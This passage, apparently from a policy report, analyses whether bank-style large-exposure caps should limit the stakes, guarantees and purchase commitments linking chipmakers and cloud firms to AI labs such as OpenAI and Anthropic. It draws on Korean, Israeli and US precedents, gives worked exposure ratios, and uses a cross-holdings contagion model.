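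The government abolished the ceiling for good in March 2009, after years of complaints that it discouraged companies from investing and hiring. Kim does not estimate how much investment was lost. The loss was probably small in the last years, because more than half of the shareholdings were exempt and the rule did not cover some of the biggest groups. The rule also limited buying shares rather than building factories, although a company that builds a factory through a new subsidiary has to buy shares in it. The complaint would be stronger in AI, because labs spend much of the money they raise from suppliers on chips and data centres.

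### Guarantees between affiliates

Korea's limit on loan guarantees between chaebol companies worked as intended. Banks used to lend to weak companies because stronger ones in the same group guaranteed the loans, and one strong company often guaranteed several weak ones.

From April 1993, a company in a large South Korean business group could guarantee affiliates' debts only up to 200% of its own equity. The government lowered this limit to 100% in December 1996. After the 1997 financial crisis, it banned new guarantees from April 1998 and gave companies until April 2000 to remove existing ones. It exempted some guarantees, such as those in government-approved restructuring, and let financial companies continue to provide guarantees.

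By Kim's figures, the covered groups' guarantees fell by about 96% between 1993 and 2000. The guarantees that the law restricted were already down by 72% in April 1997, before the crisis. Yet the Korea Fair Trade Commission later concluded that the remaining network of guarantees had set off a chain of bankruptcies. This is a reason to doubt that a partial limit on guarantees would be enough, though nobody can know how much worse the bankruptcies would have been without the early cuts.

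Kim considers the ban on guarantees the only one of five measures against the chaebol that achieved its aim. It was simple, with one prohibition and few exemptions, and after the bankruptcies even the companies largely accepted it. Kim accepts that the guarantees disappeared, but thinks the commission needs more evidence for its claims that the ban also made simultaneous failures less likely and companies financially sounder. *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) found that the average chaebol company's debt fell from about 80% of its assets in the mid-1990s to about 50% in the early 2000s. Companies outside the groups also reduced their debt, so rules on the chaebol cannot explain the whole fall.

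South Korea's ban on debt guarantees between affiliates is still in force. Such guarantees in the 47 largest groups rose from 47 billion won in 2025 to 200 billion won (roughly $140 million) in 2026, according to *대기업 계열사 간 빚보증 1년 새 4배로…금융·보험사 의결권 행사 399회* (양, 2026). Of the 2026 total, 60 billion won belongs to a group that has only just become large enough for the ban to apply and has two years to remove its guarantees, and the rest is exempt.

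Groups can also use a total return swap to get a result similar to a guarantee. An investor buys shares in a weak affiliate, and a stronger company in the group promises to cover any fall in their price in exchange for any gain. The investor has in effect made a loan guaranteed by the stronger company. Swaps between affiliates stood at 1.06 trillion won in July 2026, five times the amount of guarantees. Since April the commission has been able to act against swaps used to evade the ban, 양 reports. The commission found no new ones, only extensions of nine existing contracts.

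Korea's ban on guarantees applies only within a group, so it would not cover the guarantees in AI. Korean law generally treats a company as part of a group if the controlling person, together with relatives and affiliates, is its largest shareholder and owns at least 30%. Nvidia controls neither OpenAI nor SB Energy, so its guarantee of up to $105 billion in Ohio would be legal. Kim notes that a Korean company could seldom get a guarantee from a large group it did not belong to, but Nvidia has a reason to give an outsider a guarantee because the Ohio site will use its chips.

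Losses spread in a similar way through Nvidia's guarantees and the chaebol's, since the guarantor has to pay when its own business is probably also doing badly. But Nvidia earns far more relative to its debts than the chaebol did in 1997, and one payout would be unlikely to bankrupt it.

### Loops of ownership

The 1986 law also banned two companies in the same group from owning each other's shares. The groups complied easily within three years because such holdings made up only about 2% of their shareholdings. But the law did not cover longer loops, in which company A owns part of B, B owns part of C and C owns part of A. Several groups built more of these loops around 2000. Kim points out that Korea's ordinary company law already had a short clause that dealt with some of them, so the government could easily have closed the gap.

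South Korea banned new loops of shareholdings within business groups in July 2014 but let groups keep the ones they had. Asia Business Daily's *Group Control with 3.5% Ownership by Family Heads* reported that a decade later four groups still had loops, ten fewer than when the ban began, with twelve loops between them. *대기업 순환출자 고리·자기주식 비중 감소…소유-지배 괴리는 여전해* (서, 2026) reported that the official count rose to 1,435 in 2025 and fell to 233 in 2026. Almost all of the change came from one food group, Sajo, which joined the official list in 2025 with 1,426 loops and cut them to 220 within a year. A group whose companies own small pieces of each other can have hundreds of loops, because every route back to the starting company counts as one. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of how much money is involved.

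The ban has barely changed the gap between ownership and control. The families owned an average of 3.5% of their groups' shares in 2026, and affiliates owned 55.5%, according to 서. Many families now control their groups through a holding company instead. Korea banned holding companies from 1987 to 1999, then allowed them because they looked simpler and easier to restructure. Asia Business Daily counted 45 holding companies among 92 large groups in September 2025, up from 8 in 2016.

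Kim examined eight conversions and found that the family's share of the votes in the new holding company averaged 2.4 times its share in the old company. First the core company bought back its own shares, which carried no votes while it held them. Then it split into a holding company and an operating company, and the holding company received voting shares in the operating company that corresponded to the bought-back ones. Finally the family exchanged its shares in the operating company for new ones in the holding company, so it increased its share of the votes without spending any money.

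Circular deals in AI differ from Korean ownership loops because some of the links are purchases. When a chipmaker invests in a lab, the lab buys computing power from a neocloud, and the neocloud buys chips from the chipmaker, only the first step involves a shareholding, so a ban on ownership loops would not apply.

### Israel's limit on pyramids

In Israel the problem was a small number of indebted business families. At their peak in 2007 and 2008, roughly thirty groups controlled about 75% of the Tel Aviv stock market's value, excluding companies also listed abroad. The financial crisis then sharply reduced the value of their shares and bonds, many of which were in the public's retirement savings. In 2011 Israelis protested the cost of living, including high prices in industries the groups dominated.

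The law that followed in 2013 limited each group to three tiers of listed companies by 2017 and two by the end of 2019. Under the two-tier limit, a listed company could own another, but that one could not own a third. The law also made the groups choose by the end of 2019 between their large financial businesses and their large industrial ones. Officials had to consider concentration across the whole economy when they sold state assets. Separately, the central bank tightened limits on how much banks could lend to the groups.

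Hamdani and colleagues found that the number of groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 in 2019, and that their share of the stock market fell from over 70% in 2010 to about 30%. The law directly affected 37 companies. It does not count private companies without publicly traded debt as a tier, so in 21 cases the controlling family bought out the small shareholders or merged the company with another in the group, and went on running the same businesses.

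The groups that sold companies after 2013 mostly did so because they were in financial trouble and could no longer borrow easily. Some of the decline also came before the law. Hamdani and colleagues therefore attribute part of the decline to the limits on lending and to stronger rights for creditors. Most of Israel's law has little bearing on AI, because a minority stake in a lab is not a pyramid. The limits on lending are more relevant because they applied to the banks, which supervisors already examined, and restricted the groups without anyone having to decide which shareholdings were legal.

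### US utility holding companies

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 regulated the groups that owned American electricity and gas suppliers. Holding companies several tiers above the local utilities controlled them with small investments. They also sold the utilities engineering, management and construction services, often at inflated prices that households paid through their bills. The collapse of Samuel Insull's group early in the Great Depression ruined many small investors and turned the public against the system.

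Under the Act, a company with 10% of a utility's votes normally counted as a holding company. Groups could have no more than two tiers, and had to sell businesses outside a single industry or in states that did not adjoin. Holding companies could not borrow from their utilities, and service companies in the group had to work for the utilities at cost. The at-cost rule addressed much the same problem that arises when a cloud provider sells computing to a lab it partly owns. It was blunter than the banks' market-terms rule but easier to apply, because a regulator needed only the seller's costs, not a comparable sale. Applied to AI, it would leave the provider no profit on the computing, so few providers would want to invest in a lab.

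Hamdani and colleagues report that only two utility groups remained by 1950. The share of non-financial companies' assets controlled by business groups of all kinds fell from 55% in 1932 to 9% in 1950, but most groups owned no utilities. Only 13% of the group companies that closed or changed hands between 1937 and 1950 were on the government's list for restructuring under the Act. Outside utilities, a tax on dividends paid from one company to another did more to break up groups, because a group with many tiers had to pay it at every step.

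Hamdani and colleagues think the US measures worked because they targeted business groups specifically and because successive governments applied them for well over a decade, whereas Korea repeatedly changed its policy. They acknowledge that their conclusions are tentative because they draw on only four countries, the fourth being Japan under American occupation.

Investors eventually found ways to avoid the Act's restrictions. Before its repeal, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway held over 80% of the economic interest in the energy company MidAmerican but just 9.9% of the votes, below the Act's 10% threshold. Enron bought a utility in Oregon and claimed an exemption meant for groups that operated mainly in one state. Regulators rejected the claim only after Enron had gone bankrupt. A rule that counted only votes would also exclude Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic.

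Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Supporters of repeal argued that state and federal regulators now supervised utilities closely enough, and that the Act kept out investors who might have paid for power lines. The comparison with AI is weak on one point. Regulators could justify strict rules on utilities because households in the 1930s had no choice of electricity supplier, whereas a lab's customers can usually switch to another model.

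### Competitive bids for railway suppliers

Section 10 of the Clayton Act of 1914 is less well known than the other rules but closer to the AI deals, because it governed trade between connected companies even if they were not part of one group. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised President Woodrow Wilson, had described a chain of transactions similar to those deals. The financier J. P. Morgan sat on the board of a railway that sold its bonds to his own bank. The railway spent the money on rails from US Steel, which bought equipment from General Electric, and Morgan was also a director of both those companies.

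Congress responded by requiring a railway to hold a competitive tender when it did business with a company tied to one of its directors or senior officers. The rule applied if that person was a director or manager of the other company, or had a substantial interest in it, and the two companies' dealings came to more than $50,000 a year (roughly $1.6 million today). The railway had to accept the bid most favourable to itself. The rule applied both when a railway raised money by selling bonds and shares and when it spent money on supplies.

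The section's weakness was that it applied only when the same person had a role or interest on both sides. A supplier that owned a tenth of a railway but had nobody on its board or among its managers could sell to it without a tender. Congress delayed the section's start until 1921 and repealed it in 1990, when railways were no longer as dominant as they had been in 1914 and had long competed with lorries for freight. There is little evidence on whether it lowered the prices railways paid.

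A tender is more practical for a lab than it may seem, since Anthropic already buys computing from at least half a dozen suppliers. But a supplier may also offer to invest in the lab, which makes bids harder to compare. Suppose one supplier asks $10 billion for the computing and will also buy $3 billion of the lab's shares, while another asks $9 billion and offers no investment. If the shares are worth $3 billion, the second offer is cheaper by $1 billion. If an independent investor would pay only $1.5 billion for them, the first offer is cheaper by $500 million, because the supplier is overpaying for the shares by $1.5 billion.

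Whoever judged the bids would therefore have to value the lab. That is now easy for Anthropic, whose shares trade every day, and much harder for OpenAI. A regulator could avoid the problem by making labs hold separate tenders for shares and for computing, but some suppliers invest only because they also get the computing order, and they would probably stop investing.

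## What a cap would bind: a worked calculation

Large-exposure caps limit how much a bank can lose on a single counterparty. None of the industrial rules in South Korea, Israel or the United States set such a limit for companies. The banks' formula needs only a few changes to fit a chipmaker or a cloud company, but whether a 25% cap would bind any of these companies depends heavily on what a regulator counts as exposure.

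### Adapting the formula

A bank divides its exposure to one group by its Tier 1 capital. For an operating company that deals with a lab, the equivalent is:

Exposure ratio = (shares + loans + unpaid bills + guarantees + *f* × purchase commitments) ÷ shareholders' equity

The calculation counts shares and loans at their carrying value, the amount shown in the company's accounts, and guarantees at the most the company could have to pay. Purchase commitments are what the lab has promised to buy from the company but has not yet received, and *f* is the fraction of them that the regulator chooses to count. Shareholders' equity, meaning assets minus liabilities, is an industrial company's closest equivalent to Tier 1 capital.

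### Why a purchase commitment is not a loan

A bank that promises a credit line may have to pay out the money. Under a purchase commitment, the lab has to pay, and the provider loses if the lab doesn't. That loss is usually much smaller than the contract's face value.

Suppose a lab signs a ten-year contract for $10 billion of computing a year. The provider has spent $50 billion on buildings and chips, which it recovers at $5 billion a year. It spends another $3 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs, and keeps $2 billion as profit. The lab fails after two years with $80 billion still to pay. The provider avoids $24 billion of running costs. The calculation also leaves out the $16 billion of expected profit, just as a bank does not count interest it had hoped to earn in future. That leaves $40 billion of spending on buildings and chips that the provider has not recovered.

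That is half of the remaining contract, and the provider loses all of it only if nobody else buys the capacity. If a new customer took it at 60% of the old price, the provider would receive $48 billion over the eight years, or $24 billion after running costs. Its loss would be $16 billion, a fifth of the remaining contract.

Counting half of all commitments is therefore a severe assumption for most contracts. It is too much for a site that the provider has not started to build and can still cancel. It may be too little for Oracle, whose leases last fifteen to nineteen years while its contract with OpenAI lasts five. Nvidia has no such leases on OpenAI's behalf, but its commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to its quarterly report. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these commitments, and they depend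 on demand from all its customers, so they don't belong in the ratio for one lab.

There is still a good reason to count some part of the commitments. Francis quotes an October 2026 International Monetary Fund report on "wrong-way risk", meaning that a supplier's investments in its customers lose value just when its revenue from them is in danger. Counting only shares would leave out the risk to revenue.

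### Four pairs

The table below applies the formula to four pairs of companies. The narrow count covers shares and loans, the middle count adds guarantees, and the wide count also adds half of the lab's purchase commitments.

For Nvidia and OpenAI, the main inputs are Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI's February funding round and the Ohio guarantee of up to $105 billion. Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its private holdings of all kinds in the six months to July and had promised another $25 billion for future share purchases, so some of the OpenAI money may have been unpaid in July. The US rule for banks counts committed money in full, so the investment counts as $30 billion either way. The wide count adds nothing, because the plan for ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems was only a letter of intent and OpenAI gets most of its Nvidia chips through cloud companies.

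Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). The stake's carrying value can be no more than the total for all Microsoft's equity-method investments, which OpenCapital's *Equity Method Investments* puts at $33.7 billion as reported in April, up from $16.0 billion a year earlier. The table uses that total, so it overstates the narrow count. The wide count adds half of the $250 billion of Azure services that OpenAI agreed to buy in October 2025, without subtracting what OpenAI has used since.

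Amazon's exposure to Anthropic consists of shares worth about $161 billion at the listing price and $6.2 billion of interest-free loans. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion. Oracle has not announced any shareholding in OpenAI, so its row includes only the contract for over $300 billion.

| Pair | Shareholders' equity | Narrow count | Middle count | Wide count | Sources and dates of exposures |
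|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia–OpenAI | $229 billion (26 July 2026) | $30 billion, 13% | $135 billion, 59% | $135 billion, 59% | Nvidia, July and August 2026 |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | About $391 billion (31 December 2025) | At most $34 billion, 9% | At most $34 billion, 9% | At most $159 billion, 41% | OpenCapital, March 2026; contract of October 2025 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | About $411 billion (31 December 2025) | $167 billion, 41% | $167 billion, 41% | $222 billion, 54% | Lichtenberg and Zinner, November 2026 |
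| Oracle–OpenAI | About $30 billion (30 November 2025) | 0% | 0% | $150 billion, 500% | Contract of September 2025 |

Under the narrow count, only Amazon exceeds 25%. The middle count adds Nvidia, and the wide count adds Microsoft and Oracle.

The Amazon figure combines a November 2026 share price with equity from eleven months earlier. Profits and the rise in Anthropic's value have increased Amazon's equity since then. If that equity were now $550 billion, the narrow ratio would be 30%. The ratio would fall below 25% only if equity exceeded $669 billion, which is very unlikely because it would require a rise of more than 60% in less than a year.

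Nvidia's ratio is 59% only if the whole guarantee is counted now, although none of it takes effect until the leases begin. At Basel's minimum factor of 10% for undrawn commitments, the ratio would be 18%, and at a 40% factor it would be 31%. If a regulator counted each part of the guarantee only when its phase of the site opened, and the nine phases were equal in size, the ratio would pass 25% with the third phase. Nvidia's equity will probably be much larger by then, since the company reported earning $65.3 billion in the quarter to October.

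The table leaves out unpaid bills because companies rarely publish what a single customer owes them. These could matter a great deal for Oracle. Many business customers take about 45 days to pay. If OpenAI did too, at $60 billion a year it would owe Oracle about $7.5 billion, or 25% of Oracle's equity.

### What the companies would have to change

To comply with a 25% cap on the narrow count, Amazon would have to sell 3% to 6% of Anthropic, worth about $30 billion to $64 billion, depending on how much its equity has grown. Even the low end exceeds the $26.0 billion of shares that seven suppliers together bought at the listing, so Amazon might have to spread the sale over many months.

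Nvidia could keep its OpenAI shares but would have to cut the Ohio guarantee from $105 billion to about $27 billion. SB Energy would then need another guarantor, or would pay more to borrow. Only the wide count would affect Microsoft, which could comply by shrinking OpenAI's Azure commitment by about $120 billion or by giving OpenAI the right to cancel part of it, which OpenAI might welcome.

Oracle could not comply with the wide count and keep the business. Its limit would be $7.5 billion, which, with half of commitments counted, allows a $15 billion contract, or about three months of the present one. Oracle's equity has risen since, because it planned to raise about $25 billion in 2026 from new shares and similar securities. But even if its equity had doubled to $60 billion, the counted commitments would be 250% of it. A wide count would in effect reserve the largest contracts for the largest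 cloud companies.

Two other companies would probably exceed the cap. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic was worth about $148 billion at the listing price, or roughly 36% of the equity of Google's parent, Alphabet, at the end of 2025. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic. If Anthropic used the full amount, the notes alone would equal 52% of Broadcom's equity, which was about $81 billion in early November 2025. Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of debt owed by the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic, although the two arrangements may overlap.

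### Choosing the denominator

Equity is the obvious denominator, but others are possible. Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI is $135 billion under the middle count, and the resulting ratio varies widely with the measure of Nvidia's size.

| Denominator | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, 18 November 2026 | $3.7 trillion | 4% |
| Shareholders' equity, 26 July 2026 | $229 billion | 59% |
| Tangible equity, 26 July 2026 | $205 billion | 66% |
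| Cash from operations, first half of the fiscal year doubled | $149 billion | 91% |
| Equity minus all shares held in other companies, 26 July 2026 | $130 billion | 104% |

A company would prefer market value, which is some indication of how easily it could raise money. But market value can fall quickly, and would probably do so when the exposures went bad. Osmonbekov notes that Nvidia's was above $5 trillion in 2025, more than a third higher than in November 2026.

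Tangible equity leaves out goodwill (the premium a company paid for businesses it bought, above the value of their separate assets) and other intangible assets. Bank rules deduct goodwill from Tier 1 capital because it cannot absorb losses in a crisis. The deduction makes little difference for Nvidia. Oracle, however, has bought many software companies and carries about $62 billion of goodwill, about twice its equity in November 2025. Its tangible equity was negative, so a cap of 25% of tangible equity would forbid every exposure, including an ordinary unpaid invoice. Equity is a poor guide to the strength of such a company. Oracle's total equity was also negative in 2022, after years of share buybacks, though the company was profitable and paid its debts.

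Basing the cap on cash flow avoids the problem of old acquisitions, but the limit depends heavily on whether the cap uses operating or free cash flow. Amazon's operations generated about $140 billion in cash in 2025, of which about $11 billion was left as free cash flow after spending on data centres and other investment. A 25% cap would allow it $35 billion of exposure based on operating cash flow and less than $3 billion based on free cash flow. Because investment reduces free cash flow, a cap based on it would be tightest for the companies expanding fastest, which some people would regard as the purpose of the rule.

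The last line of the table deducts Nvidia's shares in other companies, which account for about $99 billion of its $229 billion of equity. Many of these companies are AI businesses whose value depends on the same demand as OpenAI's. If OpenAI failed, the shares would probably fall too, so they would do little to absorb the loss. Bank rules deduct large holdings in other financial companies from capital for this reason, and South Korea's ceiling similarly excluded equity that affiliates had contributed. After the deduction, Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI would be slightly larger than its remaining equity.

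Companies can also change their equity by buying back shares. Nvidia spent $39.8 billion on buybacks in the six months to July 2026. Had it kept the money, its equity would have been about $269 billion and the ratio 50%. At the end of October it had board approval to buy back another $227.3 billion, nearly all of its July equity, and Colette Kress said she meant to use that by the end of fiscal 2028. A 25% cap would discourage those purchases, because every dollar returned to shareholders would reduce the permitted exposure by 25 cents. Banks already face a similar constraint, since a bank that pays out too much capital has to lend less.

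This calculation does not show that 25% is the right number for an industrial company. A bank's equity is typically less than a tenth of its assets, while Nvidia's is 71%. If Nvidia lost the whole $135 billion, it would still have about $94 billion of equity, before any tax relief. A bank that lost 59% of its Tier 1 capital would almost certainly be closed or taken over. A regulator could set a much higher ceiling and still keep Nvidia as safe as a bank, so it would need a reason other than solvency to choose 25%.

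### Counting a lab together with its neoclouds

Under the test banks use for connected counterparties, a neocloud that gets most of its revenue from OpenAI would be grouped with OpenAI. Nvidia's guarantees for that neocloud would then count toward Nvidia's total exposure to the group.

Nvidia's ratio would rise the most. By October, Nvidia had about $13 billion of guarantees apart from Ohio and $32 billion of commitments to rent capacity from neoclouds. Adding both to the $135 billion gives $180 billion. Its equity had also grown, to an estimated $266 billion (the July figure plus the quarter's profit, minus the $28.1 billion returned to shareholders). The ratio would therefore go from 51% for OpenAI alone to 68% for the group. This is an upper estimate for these items, because not every neocloud depends on OpenAI, but it excludes Nvidia's shares in neoclouds, which would raise the ratio.

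Deciding which neoclouds belong to the group would be awkward. In 2024 CoreWeave received 62% of its revenue from Microsoft, so the half-of-receipts test would have linked it to Microsoft, even though Microsoft was using a lot of rented capacity to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI itself. A regulator would have to reassess these links every year and would need access to confidential contracts to do so.

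Oracle might also join OpenAI's group, since OpenAI could provide about half of Oracle's revenue. Nvidia's exposure to the group would then include whatever Oracle owed it for chips. In July, five unnamed customers each owed Nvidia $6 billion to $14 billion, or 10% to 22% of its unpaid customer bills. If Oracle was one of them, that amount alone would add three to six percentage points to the July ratio.

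The most extreme version would treat the whole industry as one group, on the theory that a slump in demand for AI would hurt every company in it. Nvidia's shares in other companies, promised share purchases, guarantees, neocloud commitments and leases that it expects to hand to others came to about $288 billion, or 126% of its July equity, counting the Ohio guarantee signed in August. No bank regulator groups borrowers so broadly, because a recession hurts almost every borrower in a country, and the same theory would put them all in one group. The figure is still a fair measure of how much Nvidia has staked on its own industry beyond its chip sales.

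Grouping would change much less for Microsoft, because it is mainly a customer of neoclouds and owes them money. It would also change much less for Amazon, which has its own data centres and few large neocloud holdings.

### When valuations rise

A rise in a lab's share price increases both parts of the ratio, the investor's exposure to the lab and the investor's own equity. Whether the rise loosens or tightens the cap depends on how the rule values the shares.

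Suppose a company has $100 billion of equity. It has bought $10 billion of a lab's shares and guaranteed $12 billion of the lab's rent, so its exposure to the lab is 22% of its equity. The shares then triple in price. The gain is $20 billion, or $15.8 billion after tax at 21%, and equity rises to $115.8 billion.

If the rule uses market prices, the exposure is now $42 billion and the ratio is 36%. The company must sell shares or reduce its guarantee, even though it has done nothing new. If the price falls back, the ratio returns to 22%. For this one lab, the cap is tightest when the share price is highest, which is when selling would do the most good but the investor would least want to sell.

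If the rule counts the shares at cost but uses equity as reported, the cap loosens in a boom and tightens in a slump. After the shares rise, the exposure stays at $22 billion, the ratio falls to 19%, and the company can add about $7 billion of guarantees, up from $3 billion. Suppose it adds all $7 billion and the shares then return to their original price. Its exposure is now $29 billion and its equity is back to $100 billion, so it is over the limit at 29%. It would have to withdraw support just when the lab was finding it harder to raise money elsewhere.

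Using market prices does not fully solve this problem, because a gain on one lab makes room for more exposure to another. Amazon's shares in Anthropic have gained roughly $150 billion, or about $120 billion after tax. That gain raises Amazon's 25% limit for any other company by $30 billion, and Amazon has promised OpenAI up to $50 billion. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, Amazon would lose the extra room, and OpenAI would probably be in trouble at the same time.

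Accounting rules make the comparison between companies harder still. Amazon records its Anthropic shares at market value, while Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. Under that method, a higher valuation affects the investor's accounts only when the lab sells new shares. Suppose a lab has net assets of $10 billion, of which its investor's 30% share is $3 billion. If new investors pay $40 billion for a tenth of the lab, the original investor's stake shrinks to 27%, but the lab's net assets rise to $50 billion. The original investor's share is then $13.5 billion, and it books a dilution gain of $10.5 billion. om.co reports that a dilution gain from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 was the main source of Microsoft's $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026.

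Between such events, the lab's losses reduce the investor's measured exposure, even though a lab that is losing money faster is not a safer investment. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) inferred OpenAI's loss in the quarter to September 2025 from Microsoft's share of it, and that share lowered Microsoft's measured exposure.

The method used to value shares has a large effect on the table. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's spring funding round, Microsoft's 27% stake is worth about $230 billion. If Microsoft recorded it at that value and added the gain, less tax, to its equity, its narrow ratio would be about 42% instead of 9%, almost the same as Amazon's. If shares were valued at cost, Microsoft would be at 3% and Amazon, including its loans to Anthropic, at no more than about 5%. Even on the wide count, Amazon would be at no more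 than about 18%, which is still under 25%. Nvidia would remain at 13% on the narrow count and 59% on the middle one, because it bought its OpenAI shares recently and a guarantee has no purchase price. A cap that valued shares at cost would therefore bind Nvidia's guarantees but not Amazon's much older stake.

A regulator could value the stake at cost and also exclude unrealised gains from equity, so that neither part of the ratio moved with the lab's share price. In the example, the ratio would then stay at 22% throughout. There is a precedent in banking, where the Basel rules in force before the post-2008 reforms kept unrealised gains on shares out of Tier 1 capital and let banks count at most 45% of them in Tier 2. The drawback is that the cost of an old, successful investment is a poor guide to its current value. If Anthropic failed, lenders who had relied on Amazon's reported equity would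 see much of it disappear, although the cap would have counted the shares at no more than $13 billion.

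## How a failure would spread, and whether a cap would contain it

Forcing Amazon to sell tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic shares would be worthwhile only if it made a lab's failure less damaging to everyone else. Some of the damage would spread through the shares and guarantees that a cap covers, but much of it would spread through orders, debts and share prices, which are mostly outside the cap.

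### From one lab outwards

If a frontier lab filed for bankruptcy, share prices would react first, probably within minutes. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* put AI stocks at roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. If those stocks fell by 30% and the rest held steady, the index would lose 13%. So would a pension fund that tracked it, even one with no part in any AI deal. Investors who had bought with borrowed money might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further. Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since records began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for most of it, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November review.

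The lab's corporate shareholders would write down their stakes in their next accounts. These write-downs would be the largest figures in the news, but they would not require the shareholders to pay out any cash. They could hurt a company that had promised its lenders to keep its equity above some level, but would otherwise do little.

Lost orders would hurt more slowly and for longer. A cloud provider would stop receiving the lab's payments at once but would still have to pay rent, electricity bills and interest. It would then cancel whatever chip orders it could, and the loss would spread to the chipmaker and its suppliers. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases yet to start in mid-2026, the most of any large technology company. Microsoft could fill much of that space with other customers, unlike a company that had leased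 buildings mainly for one lab.

Payments under guarantees would come even later. In Ohio, Nvidia pays only after SB Energy has tried to re-let the site and then to sell it, which could easily take a year.

Neoclouds and data-centre vehicles would probably default sooner, because many rely on one or two large customers and must make debt payments on a fixed schedule. The first losses would fall on their shareholders and junior lenders, which include private credit funds and life insurers. Banks would be among the last affected. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats a fall in AI assets as a small direct risk to euro-area banks, but warns that the effects could reach them through their strong links with funds and other non-banks.

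A lab could also shrink without failing. If it kept paying the minimum under each contract, no guarantee would fall due and no vehicle would default, but its suppliers would not get the growth they had built for. A supplier with a large stake might let the lab pay late to protect the value of its shares, and outsiders would learn of the trouble later than they should.

Trouble can also start with the supplier. Federal Reserve governor Barr said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that cloud companies and chip designers had put more than $100 billion of equity into model developers and cloud start-ups. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he called this a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the smaller companies receiving it. If a supplier's own profits fell, it might stop investing, and several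 labs could then run short of money at the same time.

### A model of cross-holdings

Three economists, Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), set out a widely used model of this process in *Financial Networks and Contagion*. Each organisation in the model owns some basic assets, such as a factory or a stream of sales, and may own shares in other organisations. Its total value is the sum of the two:

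Vᵢ = Σₖ Dᵢₖ pₖ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ Vⱼ

Here pₖ is the value of basic asset k, Dᵢₖ is the fraction of that asset that organisation i owns, and Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of organisation j that i owns. If a chipmaker has a business worth $300 billion and owns 20% of a lab worth $100 billion, its total value is $320 billion.

Adding up these totals overstates what the group is worth, because the $20 billion appears in both the lab's value and the chipmaker's. Korean critics of the chaebol made the same complaint about "fictional capital". The model corrects for this by counting only the part of each organisation's value that belongs to outside shareholders. These parts, written vᵢ, always add up to the value of the basic assets.

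The model then adds failure. Each organisation has a threshold, and if its value falls below it, it loses a further fixed amount, the failure cost. The cost stands for lawyers' fees, departing staff, lost customers and assets sold in a hurry. With failure costs included, the full equation is:

v = Ĉ (I − C)⁻¹ (D p − b(v))

b(v) lists each organisation's failure costs, which are zero if it is still above its threshold. (I − C)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, adds up direct shareholdings and indirect ones through chains of companies of any length. Multiplying by Ĉ keeps only the outside shareholders' part.

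Failure costs turn a loss into a cascade. When one organisation fails, it destroys extra value and its shareholders bear part of that loss. One of them may then fall below its own failure threshold and destroy more. Without failure costs, cross-holdings would only determine who bears a loss, and the total would stay the same. To find where the cascade stops, one assumes that nobody fails, subtracts the failure costs of any organisation below its threshold, and repeats until no new organisation fails. This gives the mildest possible outcome. Worse outcomes may also satisfy the equation, for example when two companies would each survive only if the other did.

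A cap on stakes changes C, the table of who owns whom, but not D, the table of who depends on which basic asset. In AI the most important basic asset is demand for computing, and chipmakers, clouds, neoclouds and labs all depend on it. If demand fell by half, they would all lose value even if none of them owned shares in another.

### Three companies, with and without a cap

The numbers below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The thresholds apply to each company's total value because this is simpler than using the outside shareholders' part and gives the same results.

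| | Own business | Shares held | Total value | Fails below | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 300 | 20% of the cloud company, 20% of the lab | 348 | 200 | 100 |
| Cloud company | 100 | 40% of the lab | 140 | 110 | 40 |
| Lab | 100 | None | 100 | 60 | 30 |

The lab's business now loses half its value. At 50, the lab is below its threshold, so it fails and drops to 20. The cloud company's stake falls from 40 to 8, which leaves the company worth 108, just under its threshold. It fails too and drops to 68. The chipmaker ends at about 318, weakened but far from failing. The original loss was 50, and the two failures have destroyed another 70.

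Without the cost of the lab's failure, the cloud company would have been worth 120 and survived. The lab's bankruptcy reduced the cloud company's value by a further 12, which made it fail too.

Under a 25% cap, the cloud company could hold lab shares worth at most 35, a quarter of its value of 140. It would have sold 5 of its 40 to outside investors and kept the cash. After the same shock, its remaining shares are worth 7 and the company, including its business and the cash, is worth 112, so it survives. The cap moves a loss of 4 to the outside investors and avoids a failure that would have cost 40. The best argument for a cap, and a good one, is that moving a small loss away from a company close to its threshold can prevent a much larger one.

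The result depends on what the cloud company does with the cash from selling part of its stake. If it pays the cash out to shareholders, its value shrinks as it sells, so it must cut the stake to about 33 to comply with the cap. After the shock it is worth about 107 and fails, slightly worse off than with no cap. Capital rules limit such payouts by banks, but not by companies like Nvidia.

Whether the cap works also depends on how many orders the cloud company loses when the lab fails. If the lab was also a customer, and its failure cut the value of the cloud company's own business by only 3, the cloud company would end at 109 and fail despite the cap. If lost orders cut that value by 10, the cap would have to be about 18% to save the company. If they cut it by more than 30, the company would fail even if it had sold all its lab shares for cash before the shock.

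Real companies fit this division only roughly. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia resemble the chipmaker, with big stakes and a great deal of equity. The companies near their thresholds are the neoclouds and the data-centre vehicles, which own few shares in labs but have one large tenant and a lot of debt. A cap on shareholdings would therefore mostly restrict the companies that could bear the loss.

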